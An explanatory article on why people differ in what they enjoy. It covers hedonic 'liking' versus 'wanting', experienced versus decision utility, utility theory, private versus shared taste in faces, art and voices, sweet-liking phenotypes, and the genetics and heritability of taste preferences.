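# How what people find pleasurable differs between individuals and changes within a life

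## What do pleasure, preference and utility mean?

People differ in what gives them pleasure, and each person's pleasures change over hours as hunger comes and goes, and over decades as tastes form and fade. Psychologists study this variation through ratings, neuroscientists through the brain circuits that produce pleasure, and economists through choices. Economists usually describe a person by a utility function, a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Whether such a rule can describe people whose tastes differ and change depends a good deal on what the numbers measure, and writers have used "utility" to mean at least two different things.

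Suppose two friends, Anna and Ben, order the same hot chilli curry. Anna loves it, but Ben, who is twenty-five, hates it and leaves most of it. Ten years later he orders it again and enjoys it. Changes like Ben's are ordinary. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) mentions chilli peppers and coffee among the things people learn to like.

A pleasure is an experience that a person likes for how it feels while it lasts (philosophers disagree about what, if anything, all such experiences have in common). Liking is the pleasure a person takes in something while having it. Wanting is the motivation to get it. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, shown by choosing or stated in words. Young Ben might want the curry because it smells wonderful, dislike it once he tastes it, and still prefer ordering it to looking timid in front of Anna.

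### Liking and wanting

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have spent decades showing that how much people want something can differ from how much they like it. *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2011) divides reward into liking, wanting and learning, where learning covers the predictions an animal forms about future rewards from past ones. Berridge and Kringelbach also hold that a sensation becomes pleasant only when specialised brain systems add what they call a "hedonic gloss" to it. On this account, Anna and Ben could feel much the same burn on the tongue and differ only in the gloss.

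Most of the evidence comes from rats. Because rats cannot report how much they like a taste, researchers run a solution through a tube into the animal's mouth and count its reactions on video. Sugar causes rhythmic tongue movements and paw licking, while bitter quinine causes gapes and head shakes. Human infants and apes make many of the same faces. The rat does not have to approach the food or choose to swallow it, so the count does not depend on how motivated the animal is.

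These faces appear to be more than reflexes to sweet and bitter tastes. A rat normally gapes at a very salty solution, but when its body is short of salt, it reacts to the same solution as it does to sugar (Castro, Cole and Berridge, 2015, *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*). Since the reaction changes while the taste stays the same, it must track something closer to value than to flavour.

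Experiments using that measure show the separation in several ways. When experimenters destroy the projections that carry dopamine, a chemical messenger long associated with reward, from the midbrain to the forebrain, rats may stop eating altogether, yet their faces still show pleasure at the taste of sugar. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a region that physiologists once called the "feeding center", made rats eat more than four times as much without increasing their liking reactions. If anything, they showed more signs of disgust at the sugar. Salt-starved rats with damage to the central amygdala make pleased faces when salty water reaches their mouths, but they don't seek it out or drink more of it.

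Stimulating a handful of small brain sites, which Berridge's group calls hedonic hotspots, does increase liking. One occupies about a cubic millimetre of the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the forebrain. Castro and colleagues report that a drug that acts on opioid receptors tripled liking reactions to sugar when injected there, but reduced them when injected into the rear half of the surrounding region. Eating rose to between two and eight times its normal level wherever in the region the drug went, so one injection can raise wanting while it lowers liking.

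In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, Murata and Berridge (2026) tested 26 rats and found another hotspot in a part of the forebrain that receives signals from the nose. Three drugs each increased liking reactions to sugar when delivered there. The rats did not show these reactions before the sugar arrived, which suggests that the drugs amplified an existing pleasure rather than creating one. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* suggests that intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires partly because these liking circuits are small and fragile, while the dopamine system behind wanting is large and robust.

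How much of this applies to people is less certain. A rat's facial reaction is evidence of pleasure but does not prove what the rat feels, and Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means only the reaction. Addiction, in which a person may crave a drug that gives little enjoyment, is the best-known human parallel. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach, 2015) reviews evidence that patients with depression or schizophrenia have trouble with wanting and learning, while parts of their conscious liking seem surprisingly intact.

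The evidence from healthy volunteers is less consistent and much weaker than the evidence from the rat experiments. Geaney, Treadway and Smillie (2015), in *Trait Anticipatory Pleasure Predicts Effort Expenditure for Reward*, gave 97 people a questionnaire with one scale for looking forward to pleasures and another for enjoying them when they come. The looking-forward scale predicted who would choose a tiring task (100 keystrokes with the little finger) for a slim chance of more money. Contrary to expectation, the enjoyment scale did not predict how good people felt after imagining pleasant scenes to music.

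### Utility as pleasure and utility as ranking

In 1789, Jeremy Bentham used the word "utility" to refer to pleasure and pain, and most nineteenth-century economists followed him. In their view, a person preferred curry to stew because the curry would give them more pleasure, so preference could be derived from utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces how the order of explanation then reversed. Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909 attacked the idea that pleasure comes in measurable quantities. Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, so social scientists should consider only which option a person ranks higher. In the 1930s, John Hicks and Roy Allen went further and wanted to drop quantities of utility from economics. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to the mind.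 Most economists did not follow him that far, but they came to treat the ranking as basic and utility as a way of representing it.

A utility function in the modern sense can describe someone who cares about justice or keeping a promise as readily as someone who cares about curry, so its numbers need not be connected with pleasure.

Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors wanted to bring back the older notion, which they call experienced utility, alongside the newer one, which they call decision utility. Experienced utility is how good or bad an experience feels moment by moment. Decision utility is the weight a person gives an option when choosing, which an observer infers from the person's choices. Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so their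 decision utilities are equal even though their experienced utilities differ.

Evidence from people with normal memories matters more than evidence from an amnesiac. In the best-known experiment Kahneman and colleagues describe, volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the experimenter secretly let the water warm to 15°C. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus some milder pain. Yet 69 percent of the 32 volunteers chose the long trial when told they would have to repeat one of the two, including 17 of the 21 whose reported pain clearly fell at the end. In a repeat with 37 new people, 65 percent chose the long trial.

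The proposed explanation is that people choose by memory, and that their memory of an episode depends on its worst moment and its end, and hardly at all on its duration. This weakens the argument that an observer can learn everything about people's pleasure from their choices. It does not show that people usually choose badly, because the episodes were short, the volunteers were passive, and people who compared written descriptions of a long and a short trial almost always chose the short one. Kahneman and colleagues also say that treating experienced utility as the right thing to care about requires a separate value judgement in each case.

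They then define the total utility of an episode as the sum of its moments' utilities, suitably scaled, with each moment counting equally whenever it occurs. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, sees philosophical problems in two of the assumptions behind that sum: that the value of one stretch of experience does not depend on the stretches around it, and that timing is irrelevant.

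### What a utility function requires

For decision utility the requirements are exact. A person's preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They must also be transitive: someone who ranks curry at least as high as stew, and stew at least as high as rice, must rank curry at least as high as rice. With a finite list of options these two conditions are enough. A function u then exists such that u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. (Infinite sets of options need a further condition. Gérard Debreu gave the standard exception in 1954, a person who ranks bundles strictly by the amount of one good and looks at the other good only to break ties.)

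Real people can fail both conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Its example for transitivity is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Someone who takes coffee black cannot tell any cup from its neighbour, and so is indifferent between the two, but prefers the first cup to the last.

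The usual argument that a rational person's preferences should be transitive uses the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she will pay ten cents each time to swap a stamp for one she prefers, a dealer can keep trading her the three stamps in turn, and she will have thirty cents less each time she gets back to the stamp she started with. The argument works only if she keeps paying no matter how much she has already lost.

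A function of this kind gives only the order of a person's preferences, so the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 900, 2, 1 represent the same ranking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the gaps between numbers a meaning by bringing in risk. Wikipedia's *Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem* (2010) dates their proof to 1947. They applied completeness and transitivity to gambles as well as to sure things, and added two conditions. Continuity means that if a person ranks curry above stew and stew above rice, some gamble between curry and rice is exactly as good to them as getting stew for certain. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, never reverses the person's ranking of them.

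Anna prefers curry to stew and stew to rice. We can assign curry a utility of 1 and rice a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between stew for certain and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of curry and a 40 percent chance of rice, then the utility of stew is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying each utility by 50 and adding 20 gives 70 for curry, 50 for stew and 20 for rice, which predict the same choices. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, the zero and the unit can be chosen freely, and only the ratios between differences in utility are fixed.

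Anna's 0.6 depends on her caution about risk as well as the pleasure she gets from stew. If she were more cautious, she would demand better odds before giving up a guaranteed stew, and her number for it would rise even though she liked it no better. *Expected utility* (2002) quotes Leonard Savage's 1954 warning against confusing these numbers with the older notion of utility without risk, which he thought almost obsolete.

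Now put Ben beside Anna, at both ages.

| | Curry | Stew | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben at 25 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Ben at 35 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |

Each row can satisfy every condition. Three options allow six strict rankings, or thirteen with ties, and all thirteen are complete and transitive. The conditions apply to one person's ranking at one time, so they don't require Anna's row to match Ben's, or Ben's row at 25 to match his row at 35. It is therefore not irrational, in this sense, to change one's mind about curry or to disagree with a friend about it. A problem arises only when an observer combines choices from different dates. If Ben chooses curry over stew on Monday, stew over rice on Tuesday and rice over curry on Wednesday, his preferences may be circular, or he may have had a transitive ranking each day and changed it in between.

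### Difference, change and noise

Variation in what people report or choose can come from lasting differences between people, systematic change within a person, or noise. A lasting difference recurs, so Anna rates a curry higher than Ben does whenever someone asks them. Systematic change has a cause, such as hunger, practice or age, that would move the answer in the same direction again. Noise is variation without any relevant change in the person or the dish, as when Ben answers carelessly, or hesitates between a 3 and a 4 and writes down whichever comes first.

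A single set of answers cannot show whether a person's low capacity for pleasure is lasting or temporary. The distinction matters clinically in anhedonia, the loss of pleasure that accompanies several psychiatric disorders. A patient with schizophrenia and a patient with depression may have equally high anhedonia scores on the same day. Rømer Thomsen and colleagues cite a one-year study in which raised scores persisted in patients with schizophrenia but fell in those who had recovered from depression.

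The standard tool for telling noise from the rest is retest reliability, which is how closely a person's answers agree when researchers ask the same questions twice. In the simplest model each answer is a lasting taste T plus a random error e that is fresh on each occasion. The correlation between the two sets of answers is then

r = var(T) / (var(T) + var(e)),

the share of the spread in answers that comes from lasting differences. Geaney and colleagues cite a retest correlation of 0.48 for the enjoyment scale of their questionnaire. Read through this formula, slightly less than half of the spread in scores reflected differences that lasted from one test to the next. That is one questionnaire about enjoyment in general, and ratings of particular foods or pictures could do better or worse.

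The other half isn't necessarily all noise, since real change also lowers the correlation. Researchers can separate the two by varying the time between ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ratings of dishes correlate at 0.8 after a day and at 0.5 after ten years. Tastes barely change in a day, so the shortfall from 1 is mostly noise. If the ratings are no noisier ten years later, the underlying tastes correlate at 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63, across the decade.

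Retest correlations can overstate or understate how stable people's tastes are. People who remember their first answers and repeat them will look more consistent than they are. If everyone came to like curry two points more, the correlation would still be 1 even though everyone had changed. A study of change therefore has to look at average ratings too. Hunger can make tastes look less stable than they are. Ben gives different answers when he is hungry and when he is full, and a researcher who did not record when he last ate will mistake this real difference for noise.

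## How much do people differ in what they enjoy?

Researchers can see how stable a person's taste is by asking them to rate the same things twice. To find out how much people differ, they also have to compare different people's ratings, and the result depends heavily on what people rate. Psychologists have often used faces, pictures and sugar water, which they can present to everyone in the same form.

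### Splitting ratings into parts

Most researchers on facial attractiveness used to write that people largely agree about who is attractive. In *Once More*, Hönekopp (2006) argued that their data could not show this, because most of their studies had each judge rate each face only once. He had judges rate every face more than once, then split the variation in their ratings into parts.

The same method works for food. Suppose the average diner rates curry 5, stew 4 and rice 3 on a seven-point scale. The spread among these averages is shared taste. Anna rates the dishes 7, 3 and 2 every time she is asked. Her mean is the same as the average diner's, but she rates curry two points higher and the other dishes one point lower, which is private taste. Ben always gives 3, 2 and 1, two points below the average diner on every dish, which is a difference in rater level. If Anna instead gave curry 7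 one week and 6 the next although her taste hadn't changed, the difference would be error.

Each rating is then a sum,

rating = overall average + item + rater level + private taste + error,

and the researcher estimates how much each term varies. Two ratings per item are necessary to separate private taste from error. Subtracting a person's first rating from their second removes everything that lasts, and the variance of these differences is twice the error variance.

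Hönekopp's index of private taste, which he calls the beholder index, is

b1 = private / (private + shared),

where each word stands for the variance of that part. It runs from 0, when all lasting taste is shared, to 1, when none of it is. A second index counts rater level as taste too:

b2 = (private + rater level) / (private + rater level + shared).

The choice between them depends on whether Ben enjoys food less than other people do or just gives lower ratings. We can't tell from ratings alone, so Hönekopp reports both.

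Error drops out of both indices, which matters for reading low agreement correctly. Hönekopp imagines judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.40 with one another's, but whose own first and second ratings also correlate at only 0.40. These judges agree with each other as well as they agree with themselves, so everything lasting in their taste is shared and b1 is 0. More generally, if people spread their ratings about equally widely,

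b1 ≈ 1 − (correlation between people) / (correlation of people with themselves).

In his own three experiments with faces, private taste turned out to be about as powerful as shared taste.

### Faces and abstract paintings

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) applied the method to art in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*. They asked 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces on a seven-point scale, then to rate them all again a week later. About half of the women rated by their own taste, and the variation in that group's ratings broke down as follows.

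| | Artworks: variance | Share of total | Faces: variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 0.460 | 15.9% | 1.179 | 44.7% |
| Private taste | 1.342 | 46.5% | 0.677 | 25.7% |
| Rater level | 0.380 | 13.2% | 0.260 | 9.9% |
| Error | 0.653 | 22.6% | 0.480 | 18.2% |

(Small differences between the two sessions make up the rest.) For the artworks, b1 = 1.342 / (1.342 + 0.460) = 0.74. For the faces, b1 = 0.677 / (0.677 + 1.179) = 0.36. Counting rater level as taste raises the figures to 0.79 and 0.44. So about three-quarters of the women's lasting taste in abstract art was private, compared with roughly two-fifths of their lasting taste in faces. But private taste made up slightly less than half of all the variation in the artwork ratings, because that total also includes error and rater level.

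The gap between art and faces is large, but Leder and colleagues give no margin of error for it because they knew of no sound way to calculate one. Their figure for faces has some support, since it is almost the same as the 0.37 that Hönekopp found when women rated men. The study included only young heterosexual women who knew little about art, and they judged works and faces they had not seen before. Art experts might agree more with one another, and famous paintings might draw more agreement than obscure ones.

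The other women had to ignore their own taste and guess what people in general would like. Their average ratings correlated with those of the women who rated by their own taste at 0.98 for faces and 0.64 for artworks. Averages over groups of this size are stable enough that error can't explain most of the lower correlation for artworks, so the students seem to have known which faces others would find attractive but had a much vaguer idea of which abstract paintings others would like. They also expected other people to be easier to please, as their guesses averaged 3.9 for artworks and 3.8 for faces, while the women rating for themselves averaged 3.2 and 3.0.

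There is some evidence on whether people who generally give low ratings really enjoy things less. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, Brielmann and Pelli (2019) asked 757 Americans online how much beauty they felt in pictures, then gave them a questionnaire about how much they look forward to pleasures and enjoy them. People who reported less pleasure in general also tended to give lower beauty ratings, with correlations of 0.29 for the looking-forward scale and 0.23 for the enjoyment scale.

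Someone who habitually picks high numbers would score high on both measures, so the correlations alone are weak evidence of real enjoyment. But the link was absent for the least beautiful tenth of the pictures and grew stronger the more beautiful the pictures were, whereas a habit of picking high numbers should raise ratings for all the pictures. Low ratings leave less room for people to differ, which may explain some of this pattern. Rater level probably reflects both real enjoyment and rating habits, in which case the best estimate of private taste lies between b1 and b2.

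### Landscapes, buildings and voices

Vessel and colleagues compared a wider range of pictures. They correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, so a higher figure means more agreement. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, recalculated the results from the published data:

| Pictures of | Agreement with the others' average |
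|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 |
| Landscapes | 0.60 |
| Interior architecture | 0.40 |
| Exterior architecture | 0.38 |
| Artworks | 0.31 |

Two people's ratings usually agree less with each other than with the group's average, because averaging over many people cancels out their private tastes and errors. In a large group, the correlation between one person and the average is roughly the square root of the correlation between two people. A correlation of 0.31 with the average for artworks therefore corresponds to about 0.10 between two people, and 0.85 for faces corresponds to about 0.72.

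For abstract art, at least, low agreement between people is not mainly due to inconsistency in each person's own ratings. In Leder and colleagues' data, a woman's ratings of the artworks correlated at about 0.71 with her own ratings a week later, but only at about 0.2 with another woman's.

Vessel and colleagues suspect that people agree more about natural things than about things humans make. Bruder and colleagues tried to extend the idea to sound. They asked 62 listeners to rate 22 trained singers who sang the same material as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and spoke it as if to an adult and to an infant. They predicted the most agreement about lullabies and the least about opera. Listeners did agree more on lullabies than on pop, but they agreed roughly as much on opera as on lullabies. Taste was highly individual in all five styles, and the singers whom listeners liked best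 on average changed from one style to another.

A b1 of 0.74 is easier to interpret beside the values in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018). Students rated 200 photographs of faces twice, with ten students assigned to each of six questions. For strangers' faces, b1 was about 0.18 for how old a person looked and 0.31 for attractiveness. It was about 0.82 for how much each face looked like the rater's own mother or father, where nobody would expect agreement. The women in Vienna disagreed about abstract art nearly as much as these students disagreed about which strangers looked like their parents.

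These numbers depend on which items the researcher picks. A set of equally appealing faces leaves little for people to agree about, which raises b1. Leder and colleagues deliberately mixed items that earlier raters had liked with items they hadn't. Kramer and colleagues suggest that their figure for attractiveness was lower than the 0.49 in Hönekopp's first experiment because their faces ranged from about 20 to 70 years old, while his ranged from 16 to 37. Undergraduates tend to agree that older faces are less attractive.

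The method of calculation also matters. Brielmann and Pelli, who covered the broadest material (900 pictures of animals, objects, people and scenes), attributed 58 percent of the variation in beauty ratings to private taste and only 19 percent to shared taste. They got these percentages by squaring correlations, which makes the shared part look too small if ratings are the sum of the parts in Hönekopp's equation, because the correlation between two people's ratings is then already the share of variance they have in common. In their study, two people's ratings correlated at about 0.40, and when people rated a sample of the pictures twice, their two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.88. That gives a b1 of roughly 1 − 0.40 / 0.88 = 0.55, so shared and private taste were close to even. A picture's average rating also accounted for 36 percent of the variation in individual ratings, which supports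 the larger estimate for shared taste.

### Three responses to sugar

People also differ in how much they enjoy simple bodily pleasures. Iatridi, Hayes and Yeomans (2019), in *Quantifying Sweet Taste Liker Phenotypes*, gave 148 young adults in England water and seven sugar solutions, the strongest containing 342 grams of sugar per litre. Participants tasted and spat out each sample, rated how much they liked it, then repeated the series. An algorithm grouped people whose liking changed with sweetness in similar ways.

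Nearly everyone fit one of three patterns. Of the 146 people the researchers could classify, 46 (31.5 percent) liked the solutions more as they got stronger. Another 73 (50 percent) preferred a moderate sweetness, typically around 86 grams of sugar per litre, which is less than commercial sweetened drinks contain. The remaining 27 (18.5 percent) liked the solutions less as they got stronger. Hunger and thirst did not explain the differences. The last group found the solutions somewhat sweeter overall, but the three patterns remained when Iatridi and colleagues plotted liking against each person's sweetness ratings.

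Many earlier researchers sorted people into only two groups, likers and dislikers, and the same person could fall into either group depending on the rule a laboratory used. Under one rule, people are likers only if they rate the strongest solution highest. In the English sample, this rule produced 113 dislikers, more than half of whom liked moderate sweetness best. Under another rule, people are likers if they rate a fairly sweet solution (171 grams per litre) above neutral. This produced 108 likers, and again more than half liked moderate sweetness best.

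Iatridi, Armitage and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Sweet-Liking on Body Composition Depend on Age and Lifestyle*, found the same three patterns among 126 young adults in the United States, although the middle group there preferred a sweeter solution. The patterns are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one sample. But this does not show that there are three separate kinds of people, because a clustering algorithm can also divide a continuous range of tastes into groups, and would divide a similar range in a similar way. The share of people in each group also varies with the test. In an American study whose strongest solution had only about 137 grams of sugar per litre, just 55 of 650 adults liked the solutions less as they got sweeter, perhaps because even the strongest was not sweet enough to put most people off.

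### What an average hides

*Sweet-taste liking is associated with preference for less risky and immediate rewards* (Davidovich, Shestakova and colleagues, 2026) used the stricter of the two rules. In its second experiment, 100 people rated five solutions from −100 to +100, and those who liked the strongest one best counted as likers. The bottom row below combines the two groups, weighted by size.

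| Sugar (grams per litre, approximate) | 17 | 34 | 72 | 144 | 284 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 likers | −7.6 | −5.9 | 12.0 | 31.1 | 51.1 |
| 72 dislikers | 8.3 | 9.4 | 15.3 | 6.7 | −16.4 |
| All 100 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 14.4 | 13.5 | 2.5 |

The likers enjoyed the strongest solution a great deal, and the other group on average disliked it. The pooled mean is (28 × 51.07 + 72 × −16.42) / 100, or about +2.5, so anyone who saw only that number would conclude that people are indifferent to very sweet water.

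Part of this gap comes from how Davidovich and colleagues sorted people. They defined likers by a high rating for the strongest solution relative to the others, so someone who overrated it by chance was more likely to be counted as a liker. Ratings of the second-strongest solution are better evidence of a real difference. Sorting people by chance errors would tend to lower the likers' ratings of that solution, since it had to come below the strongest, but they still liked it much more than the dislikers did (31.1 against 6.7). The two groups found the solutions about equally sweet, with mean sweetness ratings of 159 and 162 out of 200 for the strongest.

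The dislikers' −16.4 is an average over people who probably differ. In Iatridi and colleagues' sample, the same rule grouped people who enjoy moderate sweetness with people who dislike any strong sweetness. It also counted 22 of the cluster method's 46 likers as dislikers, because they liked a slightly weaker solution a little better than the strongest.

Using the average to choose for everyone can leave a minority with something they like less than their favourite. If a host had to serve all 100 people the same solution, the one with 72 grams per litre would have the highest mean liking, 14.4. If each group got its own favourite instead, the mean would be 0.28 × 51.1 + 0.72 × 15.3, or about 25.3, assuming that a point of liking means the same for everyone. Only the likers would gain, because the dislikers' favourite is the 72-gram solution that the host would serve anyway. The pooled ranking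 doesn't show the likers' preference for very sweet water because they are the smaller group.

Averages can hide this much disagreement and still be highly reliable. Researchers on faces usually report Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that estimates how closely a group's average ratings would match those of another group of the same size. If n people rate the same items, and any two of them correlate at r on average, then, provided everyone's ratings vary about equally,

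alpha = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 80 raters whose ratings correlate at only 0.10, alpha is 8 / 8.9, or about 0.90. Hönekopp uses this case to show how researchers came to overstate agreement about beauty. As more raters are added, their private tastes and errors cancel out in the average, while the part they share remains. Alpha therefore rises with the size of the group even when individuals agree no more closely.

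When women rated abstract art, any two women's ratings correlated at about 0.19. For a group of about 47, the formula gives an alpha of 0.92, which matches the value Leder and colleagues report. Another 47 students like them would probably produce nearly the same average ranking of the paintings, but that ranking would be a poor guide to what any one student likes. Even an average over an unlimited number of such students would correlate with one woman's ratings at only about √0.19 = 0.44, and so account for about 19 percent of the variation in them.

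## Why do people enjoy different things?

If Anna loves a curry and Ben hates it, one of them may taste a chemical that the other can't. Their brains might instead turn the same sensation into different amounts of pleasure, or they might have grown up eating different food. Geneticists can measure differences in the sense organs quite exactly, so studying these differences is a good way to see how much a biological difference explains about enjoyment.

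### Taste and smell

Humans have about 26 genes for bitter-taste receptors, proteins that react to particular bitter chemicals. The common versions of the best-known gene, TAS2R38, differ at three points that people nearly always inherit together. These versions largely determine how well someone can taste two laboratory chemicals called PTC and PROP. About a third of people find these chemicals tasteless, while others find them extremely bitter. According to *Phenome-wide investigation of dietary and health outcomes associated with bitter taste receptor gene TAS2R38* (Brito Nunes, Lim and colleagues, 2025), the gene accounts for 50 to 80 percent of the variation in how weak a solution people can detect.

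The gene explains much less about which foods people like. Brito Nunes and colleagues used data from UK Biobank, a health study of half a million British adults, in which up to 161,625 people rated how much they liked 139 foods and drinks. People with the bitter-sensitive version tended to give lower ratings to horseradish, grapefruit, salty food, red wine and whisky, and higher ratings to cucumber. There was no clear link with coffee or with Brussels sprouts, the classic example of a food that sensitive tasters are supposed to hate. The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that explained just 0.01 percent of the variation in liking for a food, so any effect on sprouts in this group was probably tiny.

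The effect might be larger in other groups, because the volunteers had a median age of 58 and sensitivity to bitterness often declines with age. Plant breeders have also been removing bitter compounds from vegetables since the 1990s, and cooking makes sprouts even less bitter.

Rocket, which people usually eat raw, gives a clearer result. Haydar, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *A Genome-Wide Association Study of Taste Liking in the Danish Population*, asked 6,347 Danish adults to rate 44 foods from 0 to 100, and searched the genome for variants that predicted each rating. Rocket was the only food with a result that passed the usual statistical threshold, and the variant was in TAS2R38. Each copy of the less sensitive version raised liking by 0.115 standard deviations. Everyone has two copies of the gene, and 57.7 percent of all copies in the sample were the less sensitive kind, so the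 share of the variation in liking that the variant explains is

2 × 0.577 × 0.423 × 0.115² ≈ 0.0065,

or about 0.65 percent.

Genetic differences in smell may also help explain why coriander leaves taste of soap to some people. Eriksson, Wu and colleagues (2012), in *A genetic variant near olfactory receptor genes influences cilantro preference*, asked 14,604 customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe, all of European ancestry, whether fresh coriander tasted like soap to them. About 14 percent said yes. The answers were associated with a variant in a cluster of eight smell-receptor genes, one of which responds to several of the chemicals that give coriander its smell. Each copy of the version that protects against the soapy taste multiplied the odds of tasting it by 0.81, so roughly 15 percent of people with no copies would taste soap, compared with 11 percent of people with two. The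 variant explained about 0.5 percent of the variation in tasting soap. It was more weakly associated with disliking coriander, with each protective copy multiplying the odds by 0.92.

Robino, Concas and colleagues (2019) describe in *A Brief Review of Genetic Approaches to the Study of Food Preferences* a single genetic variant that explains 96.3 percent of the differences in people's sensitivity to β-ionone, a floral-smelling compound found in several foods. People who are sensitive to it prefer food without it. But most foods contain many chemicals, and people can come to like a strong sensation. Miller-Kasprzak and Bogdański (2026) point out in *Genetic Variants Influencing Taste Perception and Food Preferences* that someone who finds coffee especially bitter may still prefer to drink it.

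Some published links between smell genes and perception are also uncertain. *From musk to body odor* retested a reported link between one gene and a grassy smell and found only weak and inconsistent support. For another gene and odour, it found an effect in the opposite direction from the one originally reported.

Many genetic variants with small effects could still add up. Haydar and colleagues estimated that all the common variants they measured together accounted for 5 to 20 percent of the variation in how much people like groups of foods, such as sweet or bitter ones. Twin studies usually give higher estimates.

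### Comparing twins

Twin studies estimate the combined effect of people's genes without identifying specific genes. Identical twins have nearly the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in how much they enjoy something, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes.

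In the simplest version, the variation among people has three parts that add up to 1. A is the part due to genes, C is the part due to surroundings that make twins alike (their parents' record collection, say), and E is the part due to everything that makes them different, including measurement error. Then

correlation between identical twins = A + C,

correlation between fraternal twins = A/2 + C,

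and subtracting the second line from the first gives A/2. So A, the heritability, is twice the difference between the two correlations.

In *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment*, Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues (2025) gave 9,169 Swedish twins a questionnaire about how much pleasure they get from music. It covered strong emotions, changes of mood, looking for new music, moving to music and feeling close to other people through it. Scores correlated at 0.55 between identical twins and 0.24 between fraternal twins. The formula gives A = 2 × (0.55 − 0.24) = 0.62, which would make C equal to −0.07. A share of variation cannot be negative, but chance or genes whose effects don't simply add up can produce a negative estimate. Bignardi and colleagues found no clear sign of such genes, so they fitted a model with only A and E, which gave a heritability of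 54 percent.

The other 46 percent covers everything that made identical twins differ, including measurement error. In earlier research, people's scores on the questionnaire correlated at 0.94 with their scores a year later. If the Swedish answers were as reliable, measurement error would account for only about 6 of the 46 percentage points. The remaining 40 would be lasting differences between people that neither their genes nor their childhood home explains.

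A heritability of 54 percent means that genetic differences account for 54 percent of the variation in musical pleasure among a group of Swedes aged 37 to 64, in the conditions they lived in. It does not mean that genes produce 54 percent of Anna's pleasure in music. If the group's experiences of music had been more alike, heritability would have been higher, even with the same genes. The figure also doesn't limit how much people can change. Something that made everyone enjoy music more by the same amount would leave the correlations between twins unchanged.

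Heritability also doesn't show how genes have their effect. A child with a slightly better ear might ask for piano lessons, make musical friends and end up loving music, and the twin method would count the whole sequence as genetic. The method assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins', except where their genes lead them into similar situations. If parents treat identical twins more alike just because they are identical, and this affects how much the twins enjoy music, the heritability estimate will be too high.

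Twin studies give heritabilities for food preferences similar to the one for music. Robino and colleagues describe a study of more than 2,000 British twins who rated 87 foods and drinks. Heritability was 36 percent for liking fruit and vegetables, 44 percent for meat, 52 percent for sweet and starchy foods, and 58 percent for strong flavours such as chilli and garlic. These figures are well above the 5 to 20 percent that Haydar and colleagues got from common variants. Part of the gap may come from rare variants, which genome scans often miss. Eriksson and colleagues note a similar gap for height, which has a heritability of about 80 percent, with common variants accounting for 45 percentage points of that. Twin studies may also overestimate heritability, and the British and Danish researchers grouped foods differently.

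### Taste in faces and pictures

Genes seem to matter less for which faces people find attractive. In *Individual Aesthetic Preferences for Faces Are Shaped Mostly by Environments, Not Genes*, Germine and colleagues (2015) studied Australian twins and estimated that genetic differences explained 22 percent of the variation in individual face preferences. Growing up in the same family explained little of the rest, which came mostly from experiences the twins did not share and from measurement error.

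In *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared across visual domains*, Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same twins' ratings and questioned Germine and colleagues' measure, which scored people on how closely their ratings matched the average. Two people can be equally close to the average and still disagree. For example, Anna and Ben could have identical scores even if Anna likes bearded faces more than most people do and Ben likes them less. Studying such scores shows why some people have more typical taste than others, but reveals little about why a person prefers some faces to others.

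Comparing the twins' ratings directly with each other avoids this problem. Averaged over faces, scenes and abstract images, the ratings correlated at 0.64 between identical twins, 0.60 between fraternal twins and 0.54 between unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. The figure for unrelated people reflects the taste that people share anyway. The extra agreement between identical twins is therefore only (0.64 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about a fifth, of the gap between strangers' agreement and perfect agreement. Some of that gap is noise, but the direct comparison supports Germine and colleagues' main conclusion that people with the same genes and the same childhood home still develop quite different tastes.

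A study of twins found that how typical a person's taste is was moderately heritable for scenes (36 percent) and faces (33 percent). For abstract images, the best-fitting model had no genetic effect and attributed 29 percent of the variation to the environment that twins shared. But this is weak evidence that genes play no part, because a model that allowed for both influences was compatible with a heritability of up to 37 percent.

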